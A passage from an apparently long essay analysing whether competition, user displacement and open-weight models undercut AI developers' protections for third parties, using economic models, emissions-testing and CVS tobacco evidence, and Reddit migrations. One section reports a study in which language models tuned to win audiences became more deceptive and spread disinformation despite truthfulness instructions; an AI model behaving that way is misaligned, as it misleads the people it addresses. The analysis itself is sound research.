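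He also thinks that moral pressure works best on firms with *rents*, meaning profits beyond what they need to stay in business. Protesters can discourage Nike, which earns rents from its brand name, from hiring children, but a subcontractor on thin margins can't afford to comply. He is more hopeful about the long run, since competition makes societies richer and richer people will pay more for ethical conduct. A famous AI company with loyal users is in a position like Nike's. The student is likely to turn to an obscure image generator, whose maker is more like the subcontractor.

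### A model in which competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, found something very different: under fairly general conditions, the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically firms behave. They start from the story behind the replacement excuse, which has three premises. Suppliers have moral concerns that they cannot act on without losing market share. Those concerns are about the consequences of their behavior. And customers benefit when suppliers behave badly, so doing so brings in business.

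That last premise is true of only some customers, so Dewatripont and Tirole sort customers by how they react when a supplier behaves better. *Ethical* customers want the product more, *indifferent* customers do not react, and *UPI* customers (unethical, present-biased or influenceable) want it less. An unethical customer gains at someone else's expense, like an employee who wants a doctor to sign a false sick note. A present-biased customer wants something they will regret, such as an unnecessary prescription for opioids. An influenceable customer believes a misleading advertisement.

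The landlord is an unethical customer in this sense. The people in the last section who preferred a model that took their side in a quarrel look more like present-biased customers, since the flattery pleased them but left them less willing to reconcile. Most users are probably close to indifferent, because they seldom ask for anything that triggers a protection.

A simplified version of the model is enough to show how the result works. (Its letters have new meanings.) A developer chooses a price *p* and a level of protection *a*. Serving one user costs the developer *c*. Protection costs the average user φ(*a*) in money, time and annoyance, so the effective price is *p* + φ(*a*), and the number of users, *D*, falls as the effective price rises. *W*(*a*) is the good that protection does for third parties, per user, compared with a rival that gives none. Finally, α is the amount of profit the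 developer would give up for a dollar's worth of that good. The developer tries to make the following as large as possible:

[*p* − *c* + α*W*(*a*)] × *D*(*p* + φ(*a*)).

At the best choice, a small change in the price must bring no gain, and neither must a small change in protection. In that order, the two conditions are

*D* + [*p* − *c* + α*W*(*a*)] × *D*′ = 0

α*W*′(*a*) × *D* + [*p* − *c* + α*W*(*a*)] × *D*′ × φ′(*a*) = 0.

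A prime marks a rate of change, so *D*′ is the change in the number of users, a negative number, when the effective price goes up a little. According to the price condition, the bracket multiplied by *D*′ equals −*D*. Putting −*D* in its place in the protection condition and dividing by *D* leaves

α*W*′(*a*) = φ′(*a*).

The developer adds protection until the loss to its users from adding a little more would equal the value the developer places on the extra good. The number of rivals and how readily users leave affect the price it charges but not how much protection it gives.

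Suppose a new rival forces the developer to make its product worth a dollar more to each user. The developer can cut the price by a dollar or remove some protection that users dislike. But if removing the protection cost less than cutting the price, the developer would already have removed it and charged a dollar more before the rival arrived. Competition makes the developer give its users more, but it doesn't change the cheapest way to do so. Dewatripont and Tirole describe two effects that cancel out. Fiercer competition makes a protective firm lose more customers, but it also lowers profit margins, so the firm loses less profit on each one.

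The result also holds when firms compete by choosing quantities instead of prices, when they quietly collude, and when customers have to search for offers. Some laboratory markets in which sellers could set their own prices fit it too. But it assumes that the cost of behaving well rises in proportion to sales, which is doubtful for AI. Much of what a developer spends on protection goes on research and training, which cost about the same for a million users as for a hundred million. A program that costs $20 million a year works out to 20 cents per user with a hundred million users and $20 per user with a million. If competition splits users among more developers, each has fewer users to spread that cost over and will buy less protection.

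The model also assumes that a firm's concern grows with the number of people it serves. This doesn't describe a developer that refuses to make the student's picture because making it is wrong, however many people ask. For such firms, Dewatripont and Tirole find that the effect of competition depends on what has made the market more competitive. If new firms enter and each firm sells less, firms give up less money by keeping to their principles, and they behave better. If competition increases what each firm sells, they give up more money and behave worse.

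### When the price cannot move

If something fixes the price, the developer can no longer win users by charging less, and protection is the only thing left to adjust. Only the protection condition still applies. Let *e* be the semi-elasticity of demand, which measures how readily users leave. When *e* is 1/3, a rise of one cent in the effective price drives away a third of one percent of users. The condition becomes

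α*W*′(*a*) = *e* × [*p* − *c* + α*W*(*a*)] × φ′(*a*),

and demand is back in it, through *e*.

Let φ(*a*) = *a*, so that protection is measured by its dollar cost to the average user. Let *W*(*a*) = 2√*a*, so that each further bit of protection does less good than the one before, and let α = 1. With flexible prices, the developer always chooses *a* = 1, a dollar's worth of protection. If its margin, *p* − *c*, is fixed at $1, the condition simplifies to *e* × (√*a* + 2*a*) = 1, and the results are very different.

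| Semi-elasticity *e* | Protection, flexible price | Margin the developer would choose | Protection, margin fixed at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | $1.00 | $8 | $4.00 |
| 1/3 | $1.00 | $1 | $1.00 |
| 1 | $1.00 | −$1 | $0.25 |

When users become three times as ready to leave (*e* rises from 1/3 to 1), the developer with a fixed margin cuts protection by three quarters. When users hardly ever leave, it gives more protection than it would with a flexible price, because it can't use its strong position to charge more. A higher fixed price makes conduct worse when customers dislike protection, because each customer is then more profitable to keep. In the bottom row, raising the fixed margin from $1 to $2 cuts protection further, to about 13 cents.

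Dewatripont and Tirole also show that when prices are fixed and customers are UPI, a firm's conduct depends on its rivals' conduct. Luring customers away from a well-behaved rival does more harm than luring them from a badly behaved one, so a firm with a conscience is less tempted to do it when its rivals behave well. The same market can therefore settle at more than one level of conduct, and an industry's low standards do not prove that higher ones would have collapsed.

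Free versions of AI assistants fit the fixed-price case best. Their price is already zero, so a developer can't realistically lower it to make up for remarks about tenants' rights that users dislike. The pressure to drop such a protection depends on how much a free user is worth to the developer through advertising or later subscriptions, and it is not worth dropping one to keep a user who will never bring in any money.

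A flat monthly subscription is harder to classify. The developer can only change the price for everyone at once, so it can't afford a discount large enough to make up for the landlord's $4,000. The irrelevance result doesn't require such a discount, because φ is an average. A slightly lower price could attract enough other subscribers to replace the landlords who leave. But developers that keep subscriptions at the same round figure for years and compete on the product are closer to the fixed-price case.

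Developers can still offer users other benefits, such as higher usage limits, faster answers or a better model. Suppose the price is fixed, and that giving users another dollar's worth of these benefits costs the developer *k* dollars. The condition for protection then becomes α*W*′(*a*) = *k* × φ′(*a*). If *k* always equals 1, better service works like a lower price and competition makes no difference. More plausibly, *k* rises as developers exhaust the cheap improvements. Competition would then reduce protection, though more slowly than if developers had nothing else to offer. In the example above, protection falls from a dollar to 25 cents if *k* rises from 1 to 2.

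Prices are probably most flexible in sales to other businesses, which pay by usage and can bargain. A developer could offer the property-management firm a discount large enough to make up for the remarks. It could also sell the firm a version without the remarks, in which case the irrelevance result would no longer hold. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when a firm offers different levels of ethical conduct to different customers, competition can raise or lower standards, depending on what the customers would do without the product.

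### A firm that cares more than its rivals

In the bottom row of the table, the developer with a flexible price sells at a loss of $1 per user. It accepts the loss because each user it takes from a rival gets an assistant that protects third parties, which is worth $2 to the developer. This can't last unless somebody covers the losses. If the developer has to break even, the best it can do is sell at cost and give 50 cents' worth of protection. If users' readiness to leave doubles again, it gives 25 cents' worth.

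This is the main exception Dewatripont and Tirole allow. It applies to non-profits, which cannot build up profits, and to for-profit firms much more ethical than their rivals, which would lose money if they followed their own preferences. At moderate levels of competition, these firms still behave better than the rest. As competition for UPI customers becomes very intense, every firm's conduct approaches that of the least ethical for-profit firm. A single for-profit entrant is enough to lower the standards of a market of non-profits to its own. As evidence, they cite a study of American hospitals, which found that non-profit hospitals facing more for-profit competition tied managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results.

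Ponthière and Stevens think this exception weakens the irrelevance result more than Dewatripont and Tirole acknowledge, because real firms usually have to break even. In their version of the model, the break-even constraint divides the firm's concern α by 1 + γ, where γ measures how tightly the constraint binds. In some cases γ grows without limit as competition intensifies, so the firm's own values lose all influence on what it does and only its customers' demand for good conduct still matters. This brings the model much closer to Baumol's view.

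It also supports a version of premise 4. The exception describes a developer that cares more than its rivals and loses users because of it, which is how Anthropic might describe itself. In the model, such a developer stays in the market but behaves like everyone else. This pressure arises only if users regard rival assistants as nearly interchangeable and developers differ more than a little in how much they care. Investors willing to pay for good conduct can delay it.

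Employees and investors also influence how firms behave. Some people accept lower pay, or a lower return, to be associated with a decent company, which makes decent conduct cheaper for every firm, including the least ethical one. Dewatripont and Tirole find that this influence persists however intense competition becomes. An engineer who would leave any company that made the student's picture therefore puts some pressure even on a developer whose owners don't care about the classmate.

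Shleifer would object to an earlier step, the simplified model's assumption that α stays the same whether the developer is rich or struggling. If owners care less about ethical conduct as they get poorer, α falls when competition reduces profits, and protection falls even if prices are perfectly flexible. In the example with a flexible price, halving α cuts protection from a dollar to 25 cents. Which account is better depends on whether people who run AI companies care less about tenants when money is short, and we can't determine that from either model.

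Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, adds that competition leads to some kinds of misconduct more readily than others. In his model, a market of many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to newcomers by moving into niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Making a sexual image of a real classmate disgusts most people, but a letter about building works that leaves out a payment provokes little emotion. Competition may therefore weaken the tenant's protection sooner than the classmate's, at least among companies whose staff would have to think about the picture.

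### What customers can see

Dewatripont and Tirole mostly assume that customers know how each firm behaves. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, keep the rest of the model but suppose that customers know only how the industry behaves on average. They point to scandals such as Volkswagen's false emissions figures, in which one firm's misconduct damaged the reputation of a whole sector. If there are *n* firms, an improvement in one firm's behavior raises the average by only 1/*n* as much, so the firm pays the whole cost of the improvement but shares the credit with its competitors.

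When customers value good conduct but cannot tell firms apart, more competitors mean worse conduct. Baland and Ferroni give an example with a simple formula. If the customers' concern and the firm's own concern are both set to 1, a monopolist provides 1.41 units of good conduct, two competing firms provide 1 unit each, and very many firms provide 0.62 each. That 0.62 comes from the firms' own values, because the customers' values no longer have any effect. Collusion would not help, because customers still could not tell the firms apart, but labels such as those for fair trade might, by showing which firm did what.

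When customers prefer bad conduct, the effect reverses and more competition improves behavior. A firm that cuts corners makes the whole industry slightly more attractive to these customers but keeps only a small part of the benefit.

When an AI assistant protects a third party, its developer seems to get all the blame from the user but only a share of any credit from the public. The landlord sees the remark about the payment in his own conversation and knows which assistant made it. People who would admire a company for protecting tenants never see the exchange, and many of them probably judge AI companies as a group.

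Even customers who know how a firm behaves may not act on their values when they buy. Ponthière and Stevens suggest that a buyer who is one of many may feel less responsible, assume that buying is acceptable because others do it, and think mainly about price and quality. They add a factor β to the model, which represents the share of people's moral concern that reaches the market. If β is below 1, firms behave worse than their customers would like, whatever the level of competition. The people who admired self-sacrificing cars but did not want to buy one may be an example, although they were also afraid of dying.

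Ponthière and Stevens also warn that the irrelevance result, under which competition makes no difference to conduct, does not imply that the conduct is good. A developer whose α is zero will do nothing for a tenant if that would disadvantage its users, whether it has a monopoly or a hundred rivals.

### Emissions tests in New York

The best evidence from an actual market comes from garages that test car emissions. New York State requires regular tests and licenses private firms to do them. A garage can please a customer by passing a car that should fail, which harms the people who breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28,001,355 tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state set the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less.

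Most of the facilities also repaired cars, and that work was worth more to them than the test fee. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage for the next year's test. A mechanic who wanted to pass a faulty car could clear its stored fault codes shortly before the test, or connect the testing equipment to a healthy car of the same model.

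Bennett and colleagues counted the rival facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each garage. The average was 1.6. After they adjusted for mileage, neighborhood, year, make and model, each additional rival raised the share of cars that passed by 0.089 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so with each additional rival, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth.

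Areas with many garages might differ from areas with few in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should have no effect. Police departments, universities and utilities ran 442 facilities that tested only their own fleets and had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals made no difference to how lenient those facilities were, or to the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to change garages. The effect of competition was concentrated in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, for which the rules made it easier to cheat by clearing codes. They still caution that they cannot prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

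They also report that newcomers led the race to the bottom, though the figures are a little less clear. New garages reacted more strongly to competition, but in most places they started out stricter. Each additional rival raised a new garage's pass rate by 0.22 points more than it raised an established garage's. With no rivals nearby, however, a new garage's pass rate was almost a full point lower. On these estimates, newcomers became the more lenient group only with about five rivals within two blocks. They had good reason to react to competition, since 40% of them closed within a year and they could not attract customers with a low introductory price.

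The total effect was modest. Bennett and colleagues estimate that if no garage had had a rival within two blocks, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure, an increase of about 2%. The harm to air quality may have been greater than this figure suggests, because a small share of cars produces most of the pollution.

Strict garages did not die out, either, even though the state had fixed the price and the nearest competitor was often a short walk away. Of the facilities that never had a rival nearby, 10.9% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those that had one. Competition therefore reduced the share of strict garages by about a sixth. This is evidence that competition lowers standards, but also evidence against the stronger claim that firms with high standards vanish.

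The AI assistants most like the garages are free or flat-rate services that hope to keep a customer for years. The landlord's request resembles a test on an old car, because the developer loses little by giving him what he wants and the tenant is not there to complain. An assistant that an employer chooses for its staff is more like a fleet facility, at least for the staff. If developers react as garages did, the first few competitors created much of the pressure on them, and another rival will add less than the last one did.

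Other differences make the comparison less certain. A garage's customer cared about little that day except the test result, while a protection affects a tiny part of what most people do with an assistant, so fewer users should leave over it. Assistants also differ more in quality than two garages on the same street. On the other hand, fear of losing their license may have kept some garages from cheating. That deterrent is missing in the landlord's case, because an assistant that keeps quiet about a tenant's payment usually breaks no law.

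### Language models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to compete for audiences in simulated markets, elections and social media, and found that the models also became less honest. In the markets, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior. This happened even when El and Zou explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

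These are relative increases, so a large one may start from a low base, and a simulated audience may be easier to fool than a real one. The people deceived were also mostly the audience. In Dewatripont and Tirole's terms, they are influenceable customers, more like the buyer who believes a false advertisement than like the absent tenant. But the experiment adds to the earlier worry about training on users' ratings, because it suggests that an assistant told to consider tenants may still learn to leave the remark out.

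In the irrelevance result, by contrast, the developer knows how much each level of protection burdens its users and deliberately chooses a level. A developer that trains on approval alone has in effect set α to zero for that part of the assistant's behavior, whatever its managers believe.

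## How much prevented harm moves to rivals and open-weight models

A developer that keeps a protection despite competition does nothing for the tenant if every landlord it stops gets the same letters elsewhere. The futility claim (premise 3) is that this always happens. The claim is about the displacement rate, but people who make it rarely estimate that rate. Nobody seems to have measured it directly for AI assistants, though researchers have come close in other settings, where a company withdrew something harmful that people could easily get elsewhere.

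### From displaced requests to displaced harm

Climate policy has the same problem. When one country taxes carbon emissions, some of its steelmaking may move to a country without the tax, and emissions rise there. This is called *carbon leakage*, and economists usually express it as a share of the fall in emissions at home. If a tax cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and raises them by 30 tonnes abroad, leakage is 30% and the world emits 70 tonnes less. Because leakage measures emissions rather than production, it can exceed 100% if the work moves to plants that burn dirtier fuel, and the tax then increases world emissions.

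The displacement rate *d*, the share of stopped requests that succeed elsewhere, is like a count of steelworks. To get from requests to harm, we also need to know how harmful the substitute is. Let *g* be the proportion by which the harm shrinks when a user has to rely on the substitute. If *g* is 0, the harm is just as bad as before, and if *g* is 0.25, it is a quarter smaller. The harm that a developer prevents is then

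requests received × share stopped × [1 − *d*(1 − *g*)].

Suppose a developer receives 1,000 harmful requests and its assistant stops 800 of them. If 60% of those 800 succeed elsewhere and the substitute is just as harmful (*g* = 0), 480 harms still happen and protection prevents 320. If *g* is 0.25, the 480 displaced requests do only as much damage as 360 would have done, so protection prevents the equivalent of 440 harms. If *g* is 0 but some users leave for good and take a tenth of the harmful requests with them, the developer receives 900, stops 720 and prevents 288 harms. That is only a tenth fewer than 320, so protection is still far from futile after a moderate loss of users.

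The futility claim holds only if *d*(1 − *g*) equals 1. If all 800 stopped requests succeed elsewhere but do a quarter less harm, protection still prevents the equivalent of 200 harms. A proponent could fairly reply that a figure close to 1 is enough. With a displacement rate of 0.98 and an equally harmful substitute, the developer prevents 16 harms out of 1,000 and could reasonably doubt that this justifies much annoyance to its users.

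Protection can also increase total harm, because *g* can be negative. If 90% of the stopped requests succeed elsewhere and the substitute makes each harm a quarter worse, *d*(1 − *g*) is 1.125, and third parties are worse off by the equivalent of 100 harms. With a displacement rate of 60%, the substitute would have to make each harm more than two thirds worse for protection to increase total harm.

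Whether *g* is positive probably depends on what the user wants. People usually try the tool that suits them best first. A criminal who wants to break into a company's network wants to cause the damage itself, or something close to it, so a second-choice tool will tend to cause less of it. But the student wants a picture and may not care what else happens to it. An obscure website might make an equally realistic one and also keep a copy or publish it, which would leave the classmate worse off than if the first assistant had complied.

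The formula leaves out another route for carbon leakage. When one country burns less coal, coal gets cheaper, and other countries burn more of it. Similarly, users who move to a permissive rival bring it money, which it can spend on improving its product for people who never used the protective developer's assistant. This could be a problem if requests like the student's make up much of the rival's business, but a few landlords' letters will make no difference to a company that sells a general assistant.

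### CVS and cigarettes

In September 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco, which had brought in about $2 billion a year according to Fortune (2015). The change covered more than 7,800 stores, and three years later no other chain among the five largest had followed, according to *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption* (Ali, Neff and colleagues, 2018). Smokers could also buy cigarettes at supermarkets, convenience stores and gas stations, so if lost sales ever move entirely to other sellers, they should have done so in this case.

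Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS pharmacy's discontinuance of tobacco sales on cigarette purchasing (2012-2014)*, used household purchase records to compare smoking households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS, both at CVS and elsewhere, or only elsewhere. They counted a household as having stopped if it bought no cigarettes for at least six months in the year after CVS ended tobacco sales. Households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop than those that had never bought them there, and the difference was larger for those that used to buy three or more packs at a time.

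The 38% figure compares the rates at which two groups of households stopped buying cigarettes, so it doesn't mean that CVS prevented 38% of the smoking. If 10 in every 100 of the other households stopped that year, for example, then about 14 in every 100 of the CVS households did. The remaining 86 or so would have kept buying cigarettes elsewhere, though perhaps not as many.

Polinski and colleagues also compared total cigarette sales, across all types of retailers, in states where CVS had at least 15% of the pharmacy market and in states where it had no stores. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Consumers buy fewer cigarettes after CVS stops selling them* reports no difference in the short term, but over eight months smokers in the CVS states cut their purchases by an average of 0.14 packs a month. According to HuffPost's *CVS Decision To Stop Selling Cigarettes Changed Customers' Lives*, sales in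 the 13 CVS states fell by 1%, or 95 million packs.

We can use the 1% fall to roughly estimate the displacement rate *d*, the share of CVS's cigarette sales that moved to other shops. If CVS had sold a share *m* of the cigarettes in those states, total sales should have fallen by *m* × (1 − *d*). A 1% fall therefore implies a displacement rate of three quarters if CVS's share was 4%, or half if it was 2%. CVS's share of cigarette sales was surely well below its share of pharmacies, because smokers buy most of their cigarettes in other kinds of shop, so a displacement rate of a half to three quarters is plausible if the 1% is right.

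However, there are reasons to doubt the 1% figure. States with many CVS stores differ from states with none, and a new tax or a local health campaign could produce a difference of that size. An effect that appears only after some months is also harder to attribute to an overnight change. The research came from the company's own institute, and CVS Health (2017) announced the results in a press release as evidence of what a private retailer can do for public health.

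Displacement is probably higher among users of AI assistants who know what they want than it was among CVS's customers, for two reasons. Ali and colleagues report that nearly seven in ten smokers want to quit, so a small inconvenience may have helped some of them do so, whereas few landlords want to be made to pay the $4,000. Going to another shop also takes more effort than opening another chatbot.

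### Two communities that left Reddit

People who lose access to an online forum can open another one in a browser, which makes their situation more like that of a refused chatbot user. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines two communities that moved to their own websites after the discussion site Reddit acted against them. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump whose members often harassed his opponents. Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, an anti-feminist forum for men who believed their looks condemned them to loneliness. Reddit banned it in November 2017.

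Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected over six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to those after it, leaving out the 15 days nearest the move, and measured the jump between the lines. We can work out from their results how much activity remained on the new sites.

| Community | Daily count | Just before | Just after | Share remaining |
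|---|---|---|---|---|
| The_Donald | Posts | 26,650 | 12,230 | 46% |
| The_Donald | People posting | 7,590 | 2,820 | 37% |
| The_Donald | Newcomers | 215 | 137 | 64% |
| Incels | Posts | 4,840 | 2,190 | 45% |
| Incels | People posting | 960 | 180 | 19% |
| Incels | Newcomers | 225 | 10 | 4% |

If we treat each post as a request, the displacement rate was a little under half in both cases, even though both communities had leaders who organized the move to a new site. Before its members lost the right to post, r/The_Donald advertised the new site at the top of its page.

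Those who moved had already been unusually active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 people from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels by username. On Reddit, the matched Trump forum users had written an average of 127 posts each, compared with 37 for everyone in that forum, and the matched incel forum users had written 320, compared with 20. After the move, the typical matched user posted a little over half as much as before in the Trump forum and about 70% as much in the incel forum. The most active quarter fell to around 25% of their earlier level, while the least active quarter posted more. Part of that difference may be statistical, because people selected for an unusually busy four months will often be less busy in the next four.

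The new Trump site was also more toxic. Among posts that mentioned the community's favorite targets, such as Democrats and "leftists", the share that a classifier rated as toxic rose 42% from its earlier average. The matched users became more toxic too, so the rise was not only because milder members stayed behind. The incel forum showed no significant change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues connect the rise to the loss of Reddit's moderation. Someone who leaves a protective service over one rule also escapes all its other rules, as does a student who moves to an image generator with no safeguards.

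If 46% of the posts moved and each did 42% more harm, *d*(1 − *g*) is about 0.65, so total harm still fell by about a third. This estimate is rough because toxic posts are an imperfect measure of harm, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say the link between toxic posts and real-world harm is unclear.

The true displacement rate was probably higher than the table suggests. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed each community to only one new site, but some members went elsewhere. Another Reddit forum, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular after the ban, until Reddit banned it too. The evidence also comes from only two cases.

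Displacement should be higher for image generators than for forums, because a forum is worth less when fewer people use it, while a student can make a picture alone. But the collapse in newcomers to the incel forum may be relevant to image generators too. Many people had come across the forum on Reddit, where they already spent time, and few went looking for it once it moved to its own site. If an image tool that millions of people already use refuses to make nude images of classmates, it may likewise deter students who would never have searched for a specialist site.

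### Models that nobody can recall

A court or a business partner could put pressure on the new forums' owners and web hosts. Nobody controls every copy of an open-weight model. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor use everywhere, improve safeguards on every copy, ban users or withdraw the model. For models with dangerous capabilities, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

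Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. CAISI also found that it might be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

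A user who switches to an open-weight model after a refusal gets a somewhat worse model than the best commercial ones. People usually express the difference as time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines many tests and looked up when a publicly available commercial model had first reached each leading open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The best commercial model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

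The lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the rest of the lag has built up in the nearly one month since. Several other well-known open-weight models were two to six months behind when they appeared, going back to Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind in 2024. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Those private models don't affect displacement, because a user whose request a public assistant refuses can't use them.

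Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 16, 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had put the average gap in general ability at four months. AISI tested earlier models in the summer and found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap has since widened. AISI also warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

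All these comparisons assume that the user can run the model. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people use them through a hosting company. That company can add safeguards, and regulators can inspect it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Someone who wants complete privacy therefore has to use a less capable model than someone who rents a server can.

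### What attackers actually use

Prevented harm moves to a capable substitute only if people use it. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, says that many people still pay for the most intelligent closed model, but that people choose open models for their lower price once those models can do a given task. It also says that open-model use is heavily concentrated on a few models. Total use would be a poor measure of how much harm moves, because people mostly use these models for ordinary work.

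Criminals do not seem to have given up on closed models. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned from Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only cases with enough detail to study. Open-weight models were available throughout that year, yet the owners of these accounts chose a model with safeguards and a company watching for misuse. Nobody has published the displacement rate for this group, which is the share who moved to a rival or open-weight model after Anthropic banned them.

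The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps organizations defend against hacking, has provided the clearest recent evidence that attackers also use open models. On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers are using security-testing frameworks in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorized access to other companies' models.

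This partly supports the futility claim, because it shows that open models are good enough for real attacks. But it doesn't show that safeguards drove these attackers to open models. Some may never have asked a guarded assistant for help, and may have picked an open model because it was cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The resellers are a different problem, because a criminal who buys stolen access to a closed model gets around the developer's controls on who may use it, which lowers the share of requests the developer stops. Their trade also shows that open models are not a perfect substitute for closed ones.

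The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. For attacks like these, one more refusal from a leading developer may prevent very little harm, since attackers can do the same thing more slowly with older tools. But open models can already do harder things. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

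### Casual and determined users

A single displacement rate averages over people who behave very differently. Many users ask for something harmful because an assistant is already open, and forget about it when the assistant declines. Others have a goal and will keep looking until they find a tool that helps. The Reddit figures are consistent with this, since the people who moved were mostly those who had posted a lot. So are Kireyev's chatbot logs, in which some users gave up after a refusal and others asked again or pushed harder.

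Suppose an assistant stops 800 users. Of these, 700 are casual, and half of them give up while the other half succeed elsewhere. The remaining 100 are determined, and all of them succeed elsewhere. The displacement rate is then 56%, and if every user would do equal harm, the protection prevents 44% of the harm. But if each determined user would do ten times as much harm as a casual one, the protection prevents only 21%. A survey that counted requests would therefore make the protection look about twice as effective as it is.

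This correction matters for hacking, where a few skilled groups can do a lot of damage. It matters less for the classmate, who is wronged about as much by a picture made on a whim as by one that took the student an evening. Letters to tenants are probably similar, because the amount at stake depends on the payment, not on how badly the landlord wants to keep it.

The number of casual users also depends on how easy the harmful act is. If a popular assistant makes the picture on request, students who would never have looked for a specialist tool may try it. These students ask only because the assistant complies, so a refusal would not send them elsewhere. Once they learn that it refuses, they may stop asking, and measurements based on refused requests would then underestimate the harm that protection prevents.

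### Harms that need the best models

For a determined user who has been refused, the remaining obstacle is what other models can do. Some harms require a model close to the best available at the time. An attacker trying to break into a well-defended network may fail with an older model and succeed with today's best. If every company with such a model refuses, little of the prevented harm moves elsewhere until an open-weight model catches up, and then the share rises quickly.

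Protection in such cases delays misuse. If attackers would misuse a new capability 50 times a month, and open-weight models match it after six months, refusals can prevent up to 300 attacks. After that, they do little to stop a determined attacker. But defenders can use the best closed models during those six months to find and repair weaknesses, and the repairs keep working after open models catch up. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for this reason. Each new generation of models starts a new delay, so some recent capabilities are always available only to the leading companies' customers.

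If even one frontier company were permissive, attackers could use its model at once instead of waiting for an open-weight one. The lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measured are therefore the longest that a developer's protections can delay attackers, and the delay lasts that long only if the developer's closest commercial rivals refuse too. There are few such companies, so it is at least conceivable that all of them would.

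Writing the landlord's letters doesn't require that kind of ability. Any model from the past few years can write a polite letter about building works, and most landlords could write one themselves, so a lag of three months or three years makes no difference to the tenant. If the assistant refuses outright, a landlord who knows about the $4,000 and wants to keep it will get letters that are about as good elsewhere.

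A remark about the payment need not send anyone elsewhere. Suppose 100 landlords ask for such letters. If the assistant refuses them all, and 95 get equivalent letters some other way while five give up, refusing protects five tenants. If it writes the letters, mentions the payment and persuades five of the landlords to pay, it also protects five tenants, and it annoys the landlords far less. More generally, a remark prevents more harm than a refusal whenever the share of users it persuades is larger than 1 − *d*(1 − *g*). High displacement, which is usually an argument against any protection, therefore favors a remark over a refusal here.

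The assistant has no milder option for the student. The student does not need a frontier model, since the picture only has to be realistic enough to humiliate someone, and open-weight image generators have been able to do that for some time. Raschka's three-month figure applies to language models, so the classmate gains no extra time from it. A refusal therefore protects the classmate mainly from students who would not bother to look for another tool. It will not stop a student who has already decided to make a picture, but it could still prevent a good share of them, since teenagers do many cruel things because they are easy.

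## Whether "someone else will do it" excuses a developer

Refusals probably prevent some of the harm that students and landlords would do, but suppose they prevent none. Every student an assistant turns away gets an equally bad picture from another tool, so *d*(1 − *g*) in the last section's formula equals 1. The classmate is as badly off whether or not the developer makes the picture. According to premise 5, the developer has no duty to refuse in that case, because refusing has drawbacks and achieves nothing. Philosophers have argued about this inference for fifty years, often with examples about weapons, and economists have more recently tested whether people act on it.

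### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

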